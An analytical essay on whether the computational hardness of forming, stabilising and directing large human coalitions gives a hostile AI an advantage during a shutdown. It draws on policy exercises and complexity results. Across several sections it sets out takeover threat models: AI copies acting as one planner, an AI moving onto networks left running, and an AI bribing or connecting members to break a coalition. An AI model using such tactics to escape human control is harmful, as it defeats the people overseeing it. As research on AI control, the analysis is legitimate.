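# Computational limits on large human coalitions coordinating against an AI

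## The question, and what "hard" means here

People who worry about losing control of an advanced AI system often assume that states, companies and network operators would pool their powers and stop it. Computer scientists and game theorists have studied parts of such a response for decades, mostly without AI in mind. They have studied how much computation it takes to sort independent parties into groups, to find terms that no group will abandon, and to plan joint action when each party sees only part of the situation. For many of these problems in their general form, either no fast method exists or nobody has found one. These results suggest an argument that, in a conflict between humans and a hostile AI, the difficulty of computing how to coordinate favours the AI if only the humans have to do it.

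Suppose a hostile AI is running on rented and stolen servers in dozens of countries, and a hundred states and companies have a few days to agree which data centres and networks to shut down. A cloud company will lose customers if it shuts down. A government hesitates to cut a network its hospitals use. Some of these states and companies know where the AI is running but have no quick way to tell the others. A partial shutdown may achieve little, since the AI can move to whatever stays on and doesn't need anyone's agreement to do so.

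Officials and analysts have role-played a similar scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which about fifty people in all played senior US national security officials. The players first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through digital systems worldwide. They judged that an effective response to a rogue AI would need rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, while a response to a Chinese attack would need mobilisation against China, and they saw little chance of doing both. They also questioned whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, since it would depend on the many companies, some of them foreign, that build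 and run the affected machines. These are opinions from a role-play whose script had already spread the AI across the world, so they are weak evidence of how a real crisis would end, but better evidence of how many separate parties would have to agree.

Vermeer (2025) reports in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* that the internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks, which connect physically at more than 1,000 exchange points. Twelve organisations operate the root servers at the top of the system that turns domain names into addresses. Nine have their headquarters in US territory, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer chose to evaluate options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, but still found it unclear whether anyone could shut the internet down effectively without the timely agreement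 of several international actors.

Cutting the electricity does not avoid this problem. Strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that even within the United States, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped system, and that on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that some of the hardware may also be outside US jurisdiction.

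### The argument in premises

A coalition is a set of separate decision-makers who agree to act together, and the grand coalition contains all of them. Game theorists describe what coalitions can achieve with a characteristic function, v(S), which gives the value that each coalition S can secure by itself. For example, if an AI survives as long as at least one of three operators, A, B and C, keeps its network up, then v({A}) and v({A, B}) are both 0, and only v({A, B, C}) is above zero, say 100. If the AI cannot use A's network, v({B, C}) is also 100, and A's consent no longer matters. A hundred members can form 2¹⁰⁰ possible coalitions, about 10³⁰, so nobody could write the function out as a table. Any real negotiation has to work from a much shorter description of who can do what.

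A unified planner is a decision-maker that chooses all of its side's actions based on one goal and one pool of information.

1. Forming a coalition, holding it together and directing its joint action are computationally hard. The support for this premise comes from theorems about dividing agents into groups, about agreements that no group would leave, and about planning on separate information. Whether worst-case theorems bind real people or machines is in dispute.
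2. The burden grows with the number of separate deciders. Theorems on team planning bear on this premise, and so do experiments with human groups of different sizes, research on how organisations ration attention, and the history of alliances and treaties.
3. A hostile AI would be a unified planner, and a unified planner has one decider. This premise stands or falls with the evidence on whether many copies of an AI share goals and information.
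4. Therefore hardness favours the AI. Cases in which many separate minds compute better than one count against this conclusion, and so does the prospect of aligned AI doing the coordinating work for humans.

However, a unified planner also has to compute its plans. An AI choosing which of a hundred data centres to occupy faces 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections too. The argument therefore works only if the humans' problem is harder than the AI's, and the extra difficulty comes from there being many humans.

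Participants in the wider debate about AI takeover tend to accept premise 3 without discussion. One well-known argument for concern assumes that AI systems have no more than human-level skill and concludes that they could win through numbers. Suppose that training such a system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to some 300 million copies working for a year. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent hardware for more. But the conclusion that they could defeat humanity depends on an initial assumption that the systems coordinate with one another against people. The same assumption is used to answer the objection that rival companies and governments would maintain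 a balance of power with their own AI systems, since only the totals matter if all the systems are on one side. There is very little discussion of how hundreds of millions of copies would agree on a plan, beyond the remark that they could write to each other.

There is some reason to take the stipulation seriously. Axios reports that AI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI overhauled its emergency response afterward. But agents can cooperate on one task without sharing all their information and pursuing the same goal, as a single planner would, and it is contested whether copies of an AI would amount to such a planner.

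### Three kinds of cost

When people say that coordination is hard, they may mean any of three things, and the argument depends on keeping them apart.

Computational difficulty is the difficulty of finding a good joint plan once the relevant facts are in one place. A university registrar scheduling exams knows which students take which courses, and the students will turn up whenever she tells them to. She still has to fit several hundred exams into ten sessions so that no student has two at once, and that problem can be too hard for a fast computer to solve.

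Communication cost is the number of messages and the time needed to gather dispersed facts and send out instructions. Suppose eight friends want to have dinner together and none of them cares which evening it is. Finding a free evening is easy once someone has all eight calendars, but collecting them takes a week of messages.

An incentive problem is a failure that remains even when everyone knows the best joint plan, because some people gain by not following it. For example, four flatmates may all know and agree to a simple rule that whoever cooks does not wash up, but the dishes still pile up because some of them would rather leave the washing to the others.

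The argument from hardness concerns limits on computation and communication. People often support it with cases where the parties did not do their share, such as states that sign a climate agreement and then miss their targets, or allies that leave defence spending to others. These parties may understand the plan well. Faster computers or better communication would not have helped them, so their failure is not evidence that the plan was hard to find. It may be evidence that human coalitions are weak, but that is a different argument and would need its own comparison with the AI side.

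The shutdown case involves all three difficulties. The players in the exercises that Smith and colleagues ran faced a communication cost, because they did not know which systems were vulnerable and the owners of the affected networks held much of the information they wanted. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign policy institute, makes the same point about AI in general, noting that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. A cloud company that keeps its servers on because a rival might do the same has an incentive problem. Given a complete map, finding the smallest set of sites whose closure would strand the AI is a computational problem. The obstacles that Colgan and colleagues describe are mostly of a fourth kind, a lack of clear legal authority and of machinery to carry out an order. The published work on stopping a rogue AI therefore gives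 good reason to think that there would be many decision-makers, but it offers hardly any evidence about computational hardness, so that part of the case has to come from theory.

The three kinds of difficulty overlap. A coalition can solve an incentive problem by agreeing on terms that no member wants to abandon, but someone must first compute those terms from information about what would tempt each member to leave.

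### Complexity classes

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input, n, which could be the number of exams. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, and a machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰ steps, which would take the same machine about 40 trillion years. Theorists call growth like n³ polynomial and growth like 2ⁿ exponential, and they count polynomial methods as fast.

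A complexity class is a set of problems that a machine can solve, or whose answers it can check, within some limit on time or memory. The main classes contain yes-or-no questions, so "find the best timetable" becomes "is there a timetable with at most ten sessions?" In order of difficulty:

- P contains the questions that a machine can answer in polynomial time. Finding a common free evening in eight collected calendars is one.
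- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. If somebody hands the registrar a ten-session timetable, she can check it quickly, however long it took to find.
- coNP is the mirror image of NP and stands level with it: here the "no" answers have a short, checkable proof. "Is this agreement safe from every group that might walk out?" is typically such a question. One group whose members would all do better by leaving together, a blocking coalition, is enough to refute the claim, while confirming it may mean ruling out every group there is.
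- PSPACE contains the questions that a machine can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Many problems of planning ahead under uncertainty belong here, because a machine can work through one possible future, erase it and reuse the space for the next.
- NEXP contains the questions whose "yes" answers a machine can check in exponential time. The proof itself may be exponentially long, such as a plan that lists a response to every series of observations that could occur.

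P is contained in both NP and coNP, which are contained in PSPACE, and PSPACE is contained in NEXP. Theorists have proved that NEXP is strictly larger than P. Nearly everyone in the field believes that NP is also strictly larger than P, but nobody has proved it, so statements about NP usually include the proviso "unless P equals NP".

A problem is hard for a class of problems if there is a fast way to translate each problem in the class into it. A fast method for solving that one problem would then solve them all. The problem is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Exam timetabling is NP-complete, so a fast method that solved every case would mean that P equals NP.

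Two further classes deal with equilibrium problems, in which a solution always exists and the difficulty is finding it. PPAD contains search problems whose solution must exist because a path with one known end must have another. Its best-known complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. CLS, a subclass of PPAD, includes some equilibrium problems and contains problems that a machine could in principle solve by improving a continuous quantity in small steps until no step helps.

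Planning gives a direct comparison between one decider and several. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) studied the problem of deciding whether any plan earns at least a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps, when there are fewer steps than possible states of the world. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had proved in 1987 that this problem is P-complete for a single planner that always sees the true state and PSPACE-complete for one that sees only part of it. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that it is NEXP-complete for a team of two or more members who share one goal but each see only part of the situation and must act on what they see, a model called a Dec-POMDP.

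No fast exact method can exist for the team's problem, and this holds without any unproved assumption. An exact method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, growing like 2^(2ⁿ). For n = 10, that number has 309 digits.

This is the most direct theoretical support for premise 2, though it does not fit the premise exactly. The complexity class rises when a second member joins and stays the same as more join, so the theorem separates one member from several but does not show that a hundred states are worse off than five. The members in the model also share a goal, and a single planner may write all their instructions in advance. The difficulty comes entirely from their acting on different observations, which could also happen to an AI whose parts had lost contact.

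### What a worst-case statement asserts

All the results above are worst-case results. A problem is hard in the worst case if no algorithm solves every instance of it quickly, where an instance is one particular case of the problem. For example, scheduling one university's spring exams is an instance of exam timetabling. Proofs of worst-case hardness usually rely on an assumption such as P not equal to NP. They show that any algorithm will be slow or wrong on some instances, and that its performance gets rapidly worse as the instances get larger.

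A problem can be NP-hard even if most instances of it, including the one at hand, are easy. Exam timetabling is NP-hard in general, yet universities publish timetables every term. If the hostile AI depends on a hundred data centres that all rely on one cable, the best plan is obvious, even though the general problem may be NP-hard. The proofs also concern how computing time grows with the size of the problem, so strictly speaking they don't establish that any single fixed size is hard, such as a coalition of exactly a hundred. Most of them also apply only to finding the exact optimum. A plan that achieves nine tenths of the best possible result may be easy to find or just as hard, and showing which requires a separate proof.

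Such a proof covers every procedure that a conventional computer can carry out, including any that an AI running on one uses to plan, so its limits are not specific to humans. Better hardware helps less than one might expect. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps for a coalition of n members, each extra member doubles the work, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more members in the same time.

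## Choosing who works with whom

People who want to act together first have to decide who will work with whom. Computer scientists call the computational version of this problem coalition structure generation. A coalition structure divides all agents into non-overlapping coalitions. Given a value v(S) for every possible coalition S, the task is to find the structure whose coalitions have the highest total value.

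Suppose four emergency teams, A, B, C and D, are cleaning infected networks, and v(S) is the number of networks that the teams in S can clean in a day as one group. Some teams have skills that complement each other, but bigger groups lose time to meetings. There are 15 ways to divide the teams:

| Division | Networks cleaned per day |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 16 |
| AB, C, D | 16 + 4 + 2 = 22 |
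| AC, B, D | 13 + 4 + 2 = 19 |
| AD, B, C | 9 + 4 + 4 = 17 |
| BC, A, D | 9 + 6 + 2 = 17 |
| BD, A, C | 11 + 6 + 4 = 21 |
| CD, A, B | 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 |
| AB, CD | 16 + 6 = 22 |
| AC, BD | 13 + 11 = 24 |
| AD, BC | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| ABC, D | 19 + 2 = 21 |
| ABD, C | 18 + 4 = 22 |
| ACD, B | 16 + 4 = 20 |
| BCD, A | 14 + 6 = 20 |
| ABCD | 23 |

The best division is AC and BD, which cleans 24 networks. A manager who starts with four separate teams and keeps making the merger that increases the total most will miss it. She joins A and B first, which raises the total from 16 to 22. No further merger helps, so she would have to split A and B to reach 24.

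With four teams she can check every division, but this soon becomes impossible. Ten agents can form 1,023 coalitions and 115,975 coalition structures. Twenty agents can form about a million coalitions and 51,724,158,235,372 structures. These counts of structures are called Bell numbers, and they grow faster than 2ⁿ.

Dynamic programming finds the best structure without listing them all. It works out the best way to divide each pair of agents, then each group of three, and so on, reusing the earlier answers. For example, A, B and C clean 19 networks as one group but 20 if C works separately, so the method records 20 for those three teams and never has to divide them again. The number of comparisons for n agents grows roughly as 3ⁿ, because each agent can be in one part of a split, in the other part, or outside the group being split. That is about 3.5 × 10⁹ comparisons for 20 agents and 2 ×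 10¹⁴ for 30. At a billion comparisons a second, the method takes a few seconds for 20 agents, over two days for 30 and almost 400 years for 40.

Much of this difficulty comes from the length of the input. The table of values has 2ⁿ − 1 entries, and dynamic programming runs in time polynomial in that number. But even if only a few hundred coalitions have any value and everyone has the list, choosing the best non-overlapping set from it is still NP-hard in general.

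### How much of the search can one skip?

Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1998) proved in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* that examining every structure with at most two coalitions is enough to guarantee a reasonably good result. These structures are the grand coalition and every way of splitting it in two. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them, or 8 of the 15 in the example.

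Every possible coalition appears in exactly one of those structures, so the search finds the most valuable coalition. The best structure contains at most n coalitions, each worth no more than that one. If no coalition has a negative value, the best possible total is therefore at most n times the best total found. In the example, the search happens to find the true optimum, 24, but the theorem only rules out totals above 96.

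No smaller search can guarantee anything, because a coalition it missed could be worth a million times more than all the others. Every coalition therefore has to appear in at least one of the structures examined, and no other set of 2ⁿ⁻¹ or fewer structures includes them all. For a hundred members, any guarantee requires examining about 6 × 10²⁹ structures.

Searching one more structure, the one in which everybody works alone, halves the factor from n to n/2. Further improvements require searching many more structures. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2009) gives figures for 24 agents. Searching the first 8,388,609 structures guarantees at least one twelfth of the best value, and searching another 119 million raises this to one sixth. Guaranteeing a quarter takes a further 22 trillion.

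These results assume that the values follow no pattern, and Sandholm and colleagues note that a guarantee may take less searching when the values do follow one. They also advise negotiators to begin with the grand coalition and consider which group to split off, instead of starting with separate parties and joining them up.

The agents can divide the search among themselves, but self-interested agents may skip their share or hide a structure that is good for the group and bad for them. Sandholm and colleagues propose a random audit, in which one agent repeats another's search and collects a fine if it finds a better structure than the other reported. If the fine is high enough, hardly any audits are needed to make honest searching almost certain. Somebody must be able to collect the fine, which is easier to arrange among trucking firms than among states. A unified planner would not need the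 audit. Humans need this extra step because they decide separately and have their own incentives, but the search itself is no harder for them.

### What the algorithms can do

Rahwan and colleagues found a way to discard most of the structures without examining them. Their algorithm groups structures by coalition size. Four teams have only five size patterns: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. For each pattern, the algorithm adds up the highest value of any coalition of each size to find the most that pattern could be worth. In the example, no team is worth more than 6 alone, so four separate teams cannot total more than 24. Once the algorithm has found AC and BD, it can drop the 1+1+1+1 pattern.

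Structures with the pattern 2+1+1 can be worth at most 16 + 6 + 6 = 28, so the algorithm has to search them. It can rule out any that include CD, because CD is worth 6 and the other two teams can add at most 12. Working with size patterns saves a great deal of computation, since 24 agents can form about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ structures but only 1,575 patterns.

Rahwan and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated values. In the most favourable case, with 27 agents, it took 0.175 percent of the time of a fast dynamic programming method. They extrapolated that method's time from runs with up to 25 agents. In the least favourable case, with 16 agents, the algorithm was only 1.7 times faster. With 25 agents, it took between 300 milliseconds and about 250 seconds to guarantee more than 90 percent of the best value. The pruning works badly when the patterns with the most structures also have the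 highest ceilings.

More recent work has sped up exact search without changing how its running time grows with the number of agents. In *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search*, Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2024) combined pruning with improved dynamic programming. The dynamic programming part, which sets the worst-case time, took 1.7 seconds for 20 agents and 3,390 seconds for 27. The time almost tripled with each added agent, and at that rate 40 agents would take well over a century. The same group wrote in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (2025) that exact algorithms can handle around 30 agents, and that the fastest reaches 30 to 40.

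For larger numbers of agents, Taguelmimt and colleagues offer a heuristic, a method that usually does well but guarantees nothing. It moves from one structure to another by merging and splitting coalitions, so it can undo a merger like the one that trapped the manager in the example. On one family of random problems small enough to check, it found the optimum 91 percent of the time, compared with 7 and 5 percent for two rival methods. It also runs on problems with thousands of agents, and on a benchmark where hundreds of disaster responders have to form teams quickly. Nobody knows the optimum for problems that large, so they could only show that the method generally did as well as or better than other heuristics.

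A coalition of a hundred members with arbitrary values is therefore far too large for exact methods to divide optimally, whether a person or an AI uses them. But a defence only needs a division that is good enough, and the heuristics may well find one.

### When everyone gains by joining

*Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (Majumdar, 2025) argues that the search is much easier when the values come from a few hidden synergies. In this model, certain sets of agents add a bonus to any coalition that contains all of them, and the rest of a coalition's value is random noise. A simple greedy method then quickly finds a nearly optimal structure with high probability. However, adding more agents to a coalition never removes a bonus, so the grand coalition has every bonus and is nearly optimal without any need to search.

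Game theorists call a game superadditive if any two separate coalitions can achieve at least as much together as apart. The partition problem is then trivial, because the grand coalition is always a best structure. A common argument is that almost all games are superadditive, since a merged group could at worst let its parts carry on as before. Sandholm and colleagues reply that merging can have drawbacks, such as added communication, antitrust penalties, a harder joint planning problem, or too little time to coordinate a bigger group. In the emergency teams example, A, B and C do worse as one group than AB and C do apart.

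Many versions of the shutdown problem are superadditive. If the AI survives on any network that stays up, every additional operator who agrees to shut down either helps or makes no difference, so the operators don't have to search through 10³⁰ coalitions to learn that they should all join. The results on coalition structures give the AI no advantage in these cases. Whether the grand coalition would stay together is a separate question.

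The coalition's members still have to decide who does what. If the value of giving a member a particular job doesn't depend on what the others do, a computer can find the best assignment of a hundred members to a hundred jobs in roughly a million steps. But the value may depend on who does the related jobs. For example, closing one data centre may be useless unless somebody else closes the site that holds its backup. With such dependencies, the problem is NP-hard in general.

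### When computing costs something

The difficulty of planning inside a coalition can also affect which coalitions are worth forming. Sandholm and Lesser (1997), in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents*, studied self-interested agents who can save money by solving a joint planning problem but have to pay for the computation. Such agents do better to stop at a reasonably good plan than to pay for a perfect one. The best coalition structure, and whether it is stable, depends strongly on the price of computation and on how quickly each agent's algorithm improves its plan. They tested the theory on vehicle routing with real data from five dispatch centres, where the problems were NP-complete and too large for any agent to solve optimally.

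Suppose two delivery firms each spend 100 on driving and 5 on computing their routes. Together they could cut their total driving costs from 200 to 170, but computing the joint routes would cost 45. Merging would cost them 215 instead of 210, so they stay apart. If the cost of computing halves, merging costs 192.50 and staying apart costs 205, so they should merge.

This only partly supports the second premise of the argument from hardness, that the burden grows with the number of deciders. A larger group's joint plan can be harder to find, and the cost of computing it can outweigh the gain from joining. But that cost comes from the size of the plan, and a unified planner that took over both fleets would face the same routing problem. Cheaper computing would also lower the cost, making larger human coalitions more worthwhile.

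### When a defence would face the partition problem

Secrecy is one reason to avoid a single large group. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the plan, a group of a hundred has about a 37 percent chance of keeping it secret, and a group of ten has about a 90 percent chance. The defenders may therefore prefer several small groups that know little about one another, and they then have to decide who goes into each.

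Rivalry also limits who will work together. The players in the RAND exercises saw little chance of cooperating with China while also mobilising against it, and competing companies may worry about antitrust law. The standard model assumes that a coalition's value does not depend on what outsiders do. This fits a shutdown badly, because if one bloc switches off its networks and a rival bloc does not, the AI can move to the rival's networks. Sandholm and colleagues exclude such side effects from their model. Including them would make the table of values much longer, because each coalition would need a value for every arrangement of the others.

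Even a defence that includes everyone may have to divide its people into teams, and an AI has to divide its copies among tasks in the same way. The AI could have an advantage if its copies are interchangeable, because then only the sizes of the groups matter. Dynamic programming can find the best division of a hundred identical agents in about 5,000 comparisons. However, copies with access to different systems would not be interchangeable. Humans can also use this shortcut to some extent, by grouping people of the same type. A hundred responders of five types, with twenty of each, can form only about four million distinguishable coalitions, compared with about 10³⁰ if each responder is unique.

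The number of parties that have to negotiate may also be small. The twelve organisations that operate the internet's root servers could divide themselves into coalitions in 4,213,597 ways, and an ordinary computer could compare them all in seconds. But somebody would first have to estimate what each of the 4,095 possible coalitions could achieve, using information that is scattered among the twelve and that some may prefer not to share.

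## Keeping a coalition from splitting

Even when everybody together can achieve the most in one large coalition, a few members may do better for themselves by leaving it together. Whether they can depends on how the coalition divides its gains. Suppose that members can pay one another, so that they can split v(N), the value of the grand coalition N, however they like. Write x(S) for the total that the members of a group S receive. A division is in the core if it meets two conditions:

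- The shares add up to v(N).
- For every group S, x(S) ≥ v(S), so no group receives less than it could secure by itself.

If x(S) is less than v(S), S is a blocking coalition. Its members could leave, take v(S) and all end up with more.

Suppose any two of A, B and C can secure 1, and all three together also secure 1. If they split it equally, A and B receive 2/3 between them and would do better to leave and take 1/2 each. C, who now has nothing, can offer B 0.6 to switch and keep 0.4. Then A can offer C 0.5, and so on without end. No other division works either, because each pair has to receive at least 1:

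x(A) + x(B) ≥ 1
x(A) + x(C) ≥ 1
x(B) + x(C) ≥ 1

Adding these up counts each share twice, so twice the total must be at least 3, and the total at least 1.5. The three have only 1 to share, so the core is empty. If v(N) rises to 1.5, the core contains exactly one division, 1/2 each. If v(N) rises to 2, the core contains many divisions.

Some pairs can be stronger than others. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which the three pairs can secure 20, 30 and 40. All three members together must secure at least 45 for no pair to gain by leaving. At exactly 45, the only stable shares are 5, 15 and 25.

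A common threat can stabilize a coalition by making it more valuable to stay or less valuable to leave. In a three-member coalition, if a hostile AI reduces what any two members can secure on their own from 1 to 2/3, a total of 1 is enough to keep all three together. In the shutdown case, the AI survives if any network stays up, so smaller groups secure nothing and any division of the total that leaves no member worse off is in the core.

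An outsider can also destabilize a coalition. Suppose three members can get v(N) = 1.5 together, any two can get 1 on their own, and the AI promises an extra 0.1 to whichever pair leaves first. Each pair can now get 1.1, so the coalition needs 1.65 to hold together, which is 0.15 more than it has, while the offer would cost the AI only 0.1. If v(N) were 2, the AI would have to offer more than 1/3. The offer works only if people believe it, and they may not trust a hostile AI to pay.

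A state that drops out of a shutdown still benefits if the others go ahead and succeed. The model leaves out this temptation, because it assumes that a group that leaves gets only what it can secure by itself. The same temptation is why economists' models of environmental treaties often predict that only treaties with few members will be stable.

### What it costs to hold a coalition together

A rich state or a common fund could offer the coalition extra money on condition that nobody leaves. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest such payment that makes the core non-empty. This cost is 0.5 in the three-member example.

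If there are n equal members and any q of them can do the job, the cost of stability is n/q − 1 times the value of the job. For a hundred network operators, this cost is zero if the shutdown needs all of them, about 0.49 times the value if it needs 67, and about 0.96 times the value if it needs 51. A plan that can survive some defections is more expensive to stabilise because many different groups could do the job without the rest.

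A plan that needs everybody is very easy to disrupt with bribes. If a shutdown is worth 100 and needs all hundred operators, an equal split gives each operator 1. If the AI then offers 2 to the first operator who defects, the coalition has to give every operator at least 2 to be sure they all stay, so it needs at least 200 to counter a single offer of 2.

For superadditive games, in which groups never lose by merging, Bachrach and colleagues proved that the cost of stability, the smallest subsidy that keeps every group from leaving, is at most √n − 1 times v(N), the value of the whole coalition. With a hundred members, this bound is nine times v(N). The games that need large subsidies have many overlapping groups that could each succeed alone. For example, seven members can form seven groups of three so that any two groups share exactly one member. If each group can secure 1 alone, its members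 must together receive at least 1 to stay. Each member belongs to three groups, so adding up the seven groups' payments counts every member three times, and the total paid must be at least 7/3. If a group's value depends only on its size, a subsidy equal to v(N) is always enough.

Large coalitions can be much cheaper to stabilise if small groups do all the useful work. Suppose people work in pairs, each pair produces 1, and anyone left over produces nothing. Three people produce 1 but need 1.5 to keep every pair from leaving, so they need a subsidy of 50 percent. A hundred and one people produce 50 and need 50.5, so 1 percent is enough. Myrna Wooders and other economists have proved more generally that when small groups can achieve nearly all the gains from cooperation, large games have approximate cores, meaning divisions of the proceeds under which no group can gain more than a little per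 head by leaving.

This probably applies to some defensive work, such as cleaning infected machines. It does not apply to a shutdown that needs two thirds of all operators, because the effective group grows with the coalition and the subsidy stays at about half the value.

The three members in the example can see that their core is empty, so their problem is one of incentives. Computation matters when the coalition is too large for anyone to work out whether its terms are stable.

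### Checking the terms

A hundred members can form about 10³⁰ groups, and the core includes a condition for each group. In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) asked how hard it is to check these conditions when the game has a short description. In their example, cities divide the income from the highways that connect them. Each pair of cities has a number, which may be negative, and a group's value is the sum of the numbers for the pairs it contains.

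They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a division is outside the core, and also whether the core is empty. Confirming that a division is stable is therefore coNP-complete. In these games, the core is empty exactly when the cities can be split into two groups so that the numbers on the roads between them add up to less than zero, and finding such a split is the hard part. If no road has a negative number, the core is never empty and a fast algorithm can check any division.

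Highway games cannot describe the three-member example, because three pairs worth 1 each would make the whole group worth 3. A richer description uses rules that add or subtract value when certain members are present. In the example, one rule for each pair would add 1, and a fourth rule would subtract 2 when all three members are present. Greco and colleagues proved that deciding whether the core is non-empty is still coNP-complete for games described by such rules. The problem stays in coNP for any description that allows a group's value to be computed quickly.

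The proof shows that when the core is empty, there is always a short way to demonstrate it. With a hundred members, some set of at most 101 of the roughly 10³⁰ conditions is enough to produce a contradiction, though somebody still has to find that set. In the example with three members, four conditions suffice: one for each pair and the limit on the total.

Accepting approximate stability does not always make the problem easier. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether a division is unstable remains NP-complete even when each group may fall short of its value by a fixed amount. Bachrach and colleagues found that approximation does help in games where each member has a weight and a group succeeds if its total weight reaches a threshold. Computing the exact cost of stability in these games is coNP-hard when the weights are large numbers, but a fast method can get within any chosen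 margin, such as 1 percent. Paying members in proportion to their weight requires at most twice the smallest total that would keep them together, so a coalition with money to spare can avoid some of the computation by overpaying.

### When members care who their partners are

Money cannot settle every dispute about partners. A hedonic game is a model in which each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition, and nobody can pay anyone else to accept a worse one. Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, gives an example with three agents who would all rather be alone than in a group of three:

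| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | with B | with C | alone |
| B | with C | with A | alone |
| C | with A | with B | alone |

No division of A, B and C is stable. If A and B pair up, B and C would both rather be together. If B and C pair up, C and A would rather be together, and if C and A pair up, A and B would. If all three are alone, any two would rather pair up.

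How hard it is to find out whether a stable division exists depends on how the agents describe their preferences. If every agent lists all the coalitions it likes at least as much as being alone, one can quickly check whether a proposed division is stable by going through the lists. Woeginger reports Ballester's proof that deciding whether any stable division exists is still NP-complete.

The lists can be very long, so many researchers study additive games, in which each agent gives every other agent a number and values a coalition by adding up its members' numbers. Even checking that a proposed division is stable is coNP-complete in these games. Deciding whether a stable division exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that contains both NP and coNP and lies within PSPACE.

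The problem is at the second level because it nests a search for a group that would object inside a search for a division that no group objects to. NP requires a proof of a "yes" answer that can be checked quickly. The natural proof is the division itself, but checking it is slow because it requires ruling out every group that might object. Greco and colleagues showed that the question stays in coNP when members can pay each other, so side payments can make stable terms easier to find as well as more likely to exist.

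*Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (Peters, 2015) proves that the additive problem stays at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy even if any two agents value each other equally and each agent cares about at most ten others. Finding a blocking coalition in an additive game is NP-complete, and software now solves many practical instances of NP-complete problems. Peters expects that finding a stable division will take exponentially many runs of this software.

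NP-hardness can arise from ordinary preferences. *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games* (Peters and Elkind, 2015) showed that it is enough if agents can rank possible partners in any order and are somewhat averse to coalitions that include enemies. States with old rivalries plausibly meet both conditions.

A common threat could also help, because a stable division always exists if all agents rank coalitions in the same way, for instance by how likely each is to defeat the AI. The members of the highest-ranked coalition have no reason to leave it, so they can be set aside and the process repeated with everyone else. But finding the highest-ranked coalition may be hard. Woeginger describes a case where agents refuse to work with any enemy and otherwise want as many friends as possible. A stable division always exists, but it must include a largest group of mutual friends, which is NP-hard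 to find. If agents instead put friends first and only then try to avoid enemies, a fast method finds a stable division.

### Who can leave together

The definition of the core assumes that any group can leave, including groups whose members have never spoken to each other. *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (Bousquet, Li and Vetta, 2015) studies games in which a group can act only if its members can communicate without going through outsiders. If such a game is superadditive and the network of contacts has no loops, the core is never empty.

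Suppose that B and C in the original example can deal with each other only through A. They can no longer leave as a pair, so the core is non-empty even when v(N) = 1. But the only division in the core gives everything to A, which B and C may find hard to accept. A hostile AI could also undo this kind of stability by putting B and C in touch.

Real networks have loops but may still be close to a tree. Theorists measure this with treewidth, which is 1 for a tree and grows as the network becomes more tangled. Bousquet and colleagues cite a theorem that the total needed for stability is at most v(N) × (treewidth + 1). A triangle has treewidth 2, so the bound for the original example is 3, twice what the members need. For the games that Greco and colleagues studied, low treewidth in the network of rules also makes it easy to check a division and to tell whether the core is empty.

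A simple pattern of relationships helps much less in hedonic games, where agents care only about who is in their own group. *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth* (Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis, 2024) shows that checking whether a division into groups is stable is easy if the relationships form a tree, but coNP-complete even if every relationship involves one of the same two agents. An alliance built around two leading powers could have this second pattern.

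Limiting the size of the groups that might leave helps more with checking whether a division is safe than with finding a safe one. A computer can check a division by trying every group up to the size limit. A hundred members can form about 79 million groups of up to five, which a machine that checks a billion groups a second can try in less than a tenth of a second. Trying all groups of up to ten would take over five hours. But finding a division that is safe from all groups of up to three is still NP-complete.

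Even when no group up to a given size can gain by leaving, a larger group might. *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games* (Demeulemeester and Peters, 2024) proves, for a family of hedonic games, an upper bound on the factor by which members of the larger group can improve their position. Sometimes larger groups can gain less than smaller ones.

### The adversary has to search too

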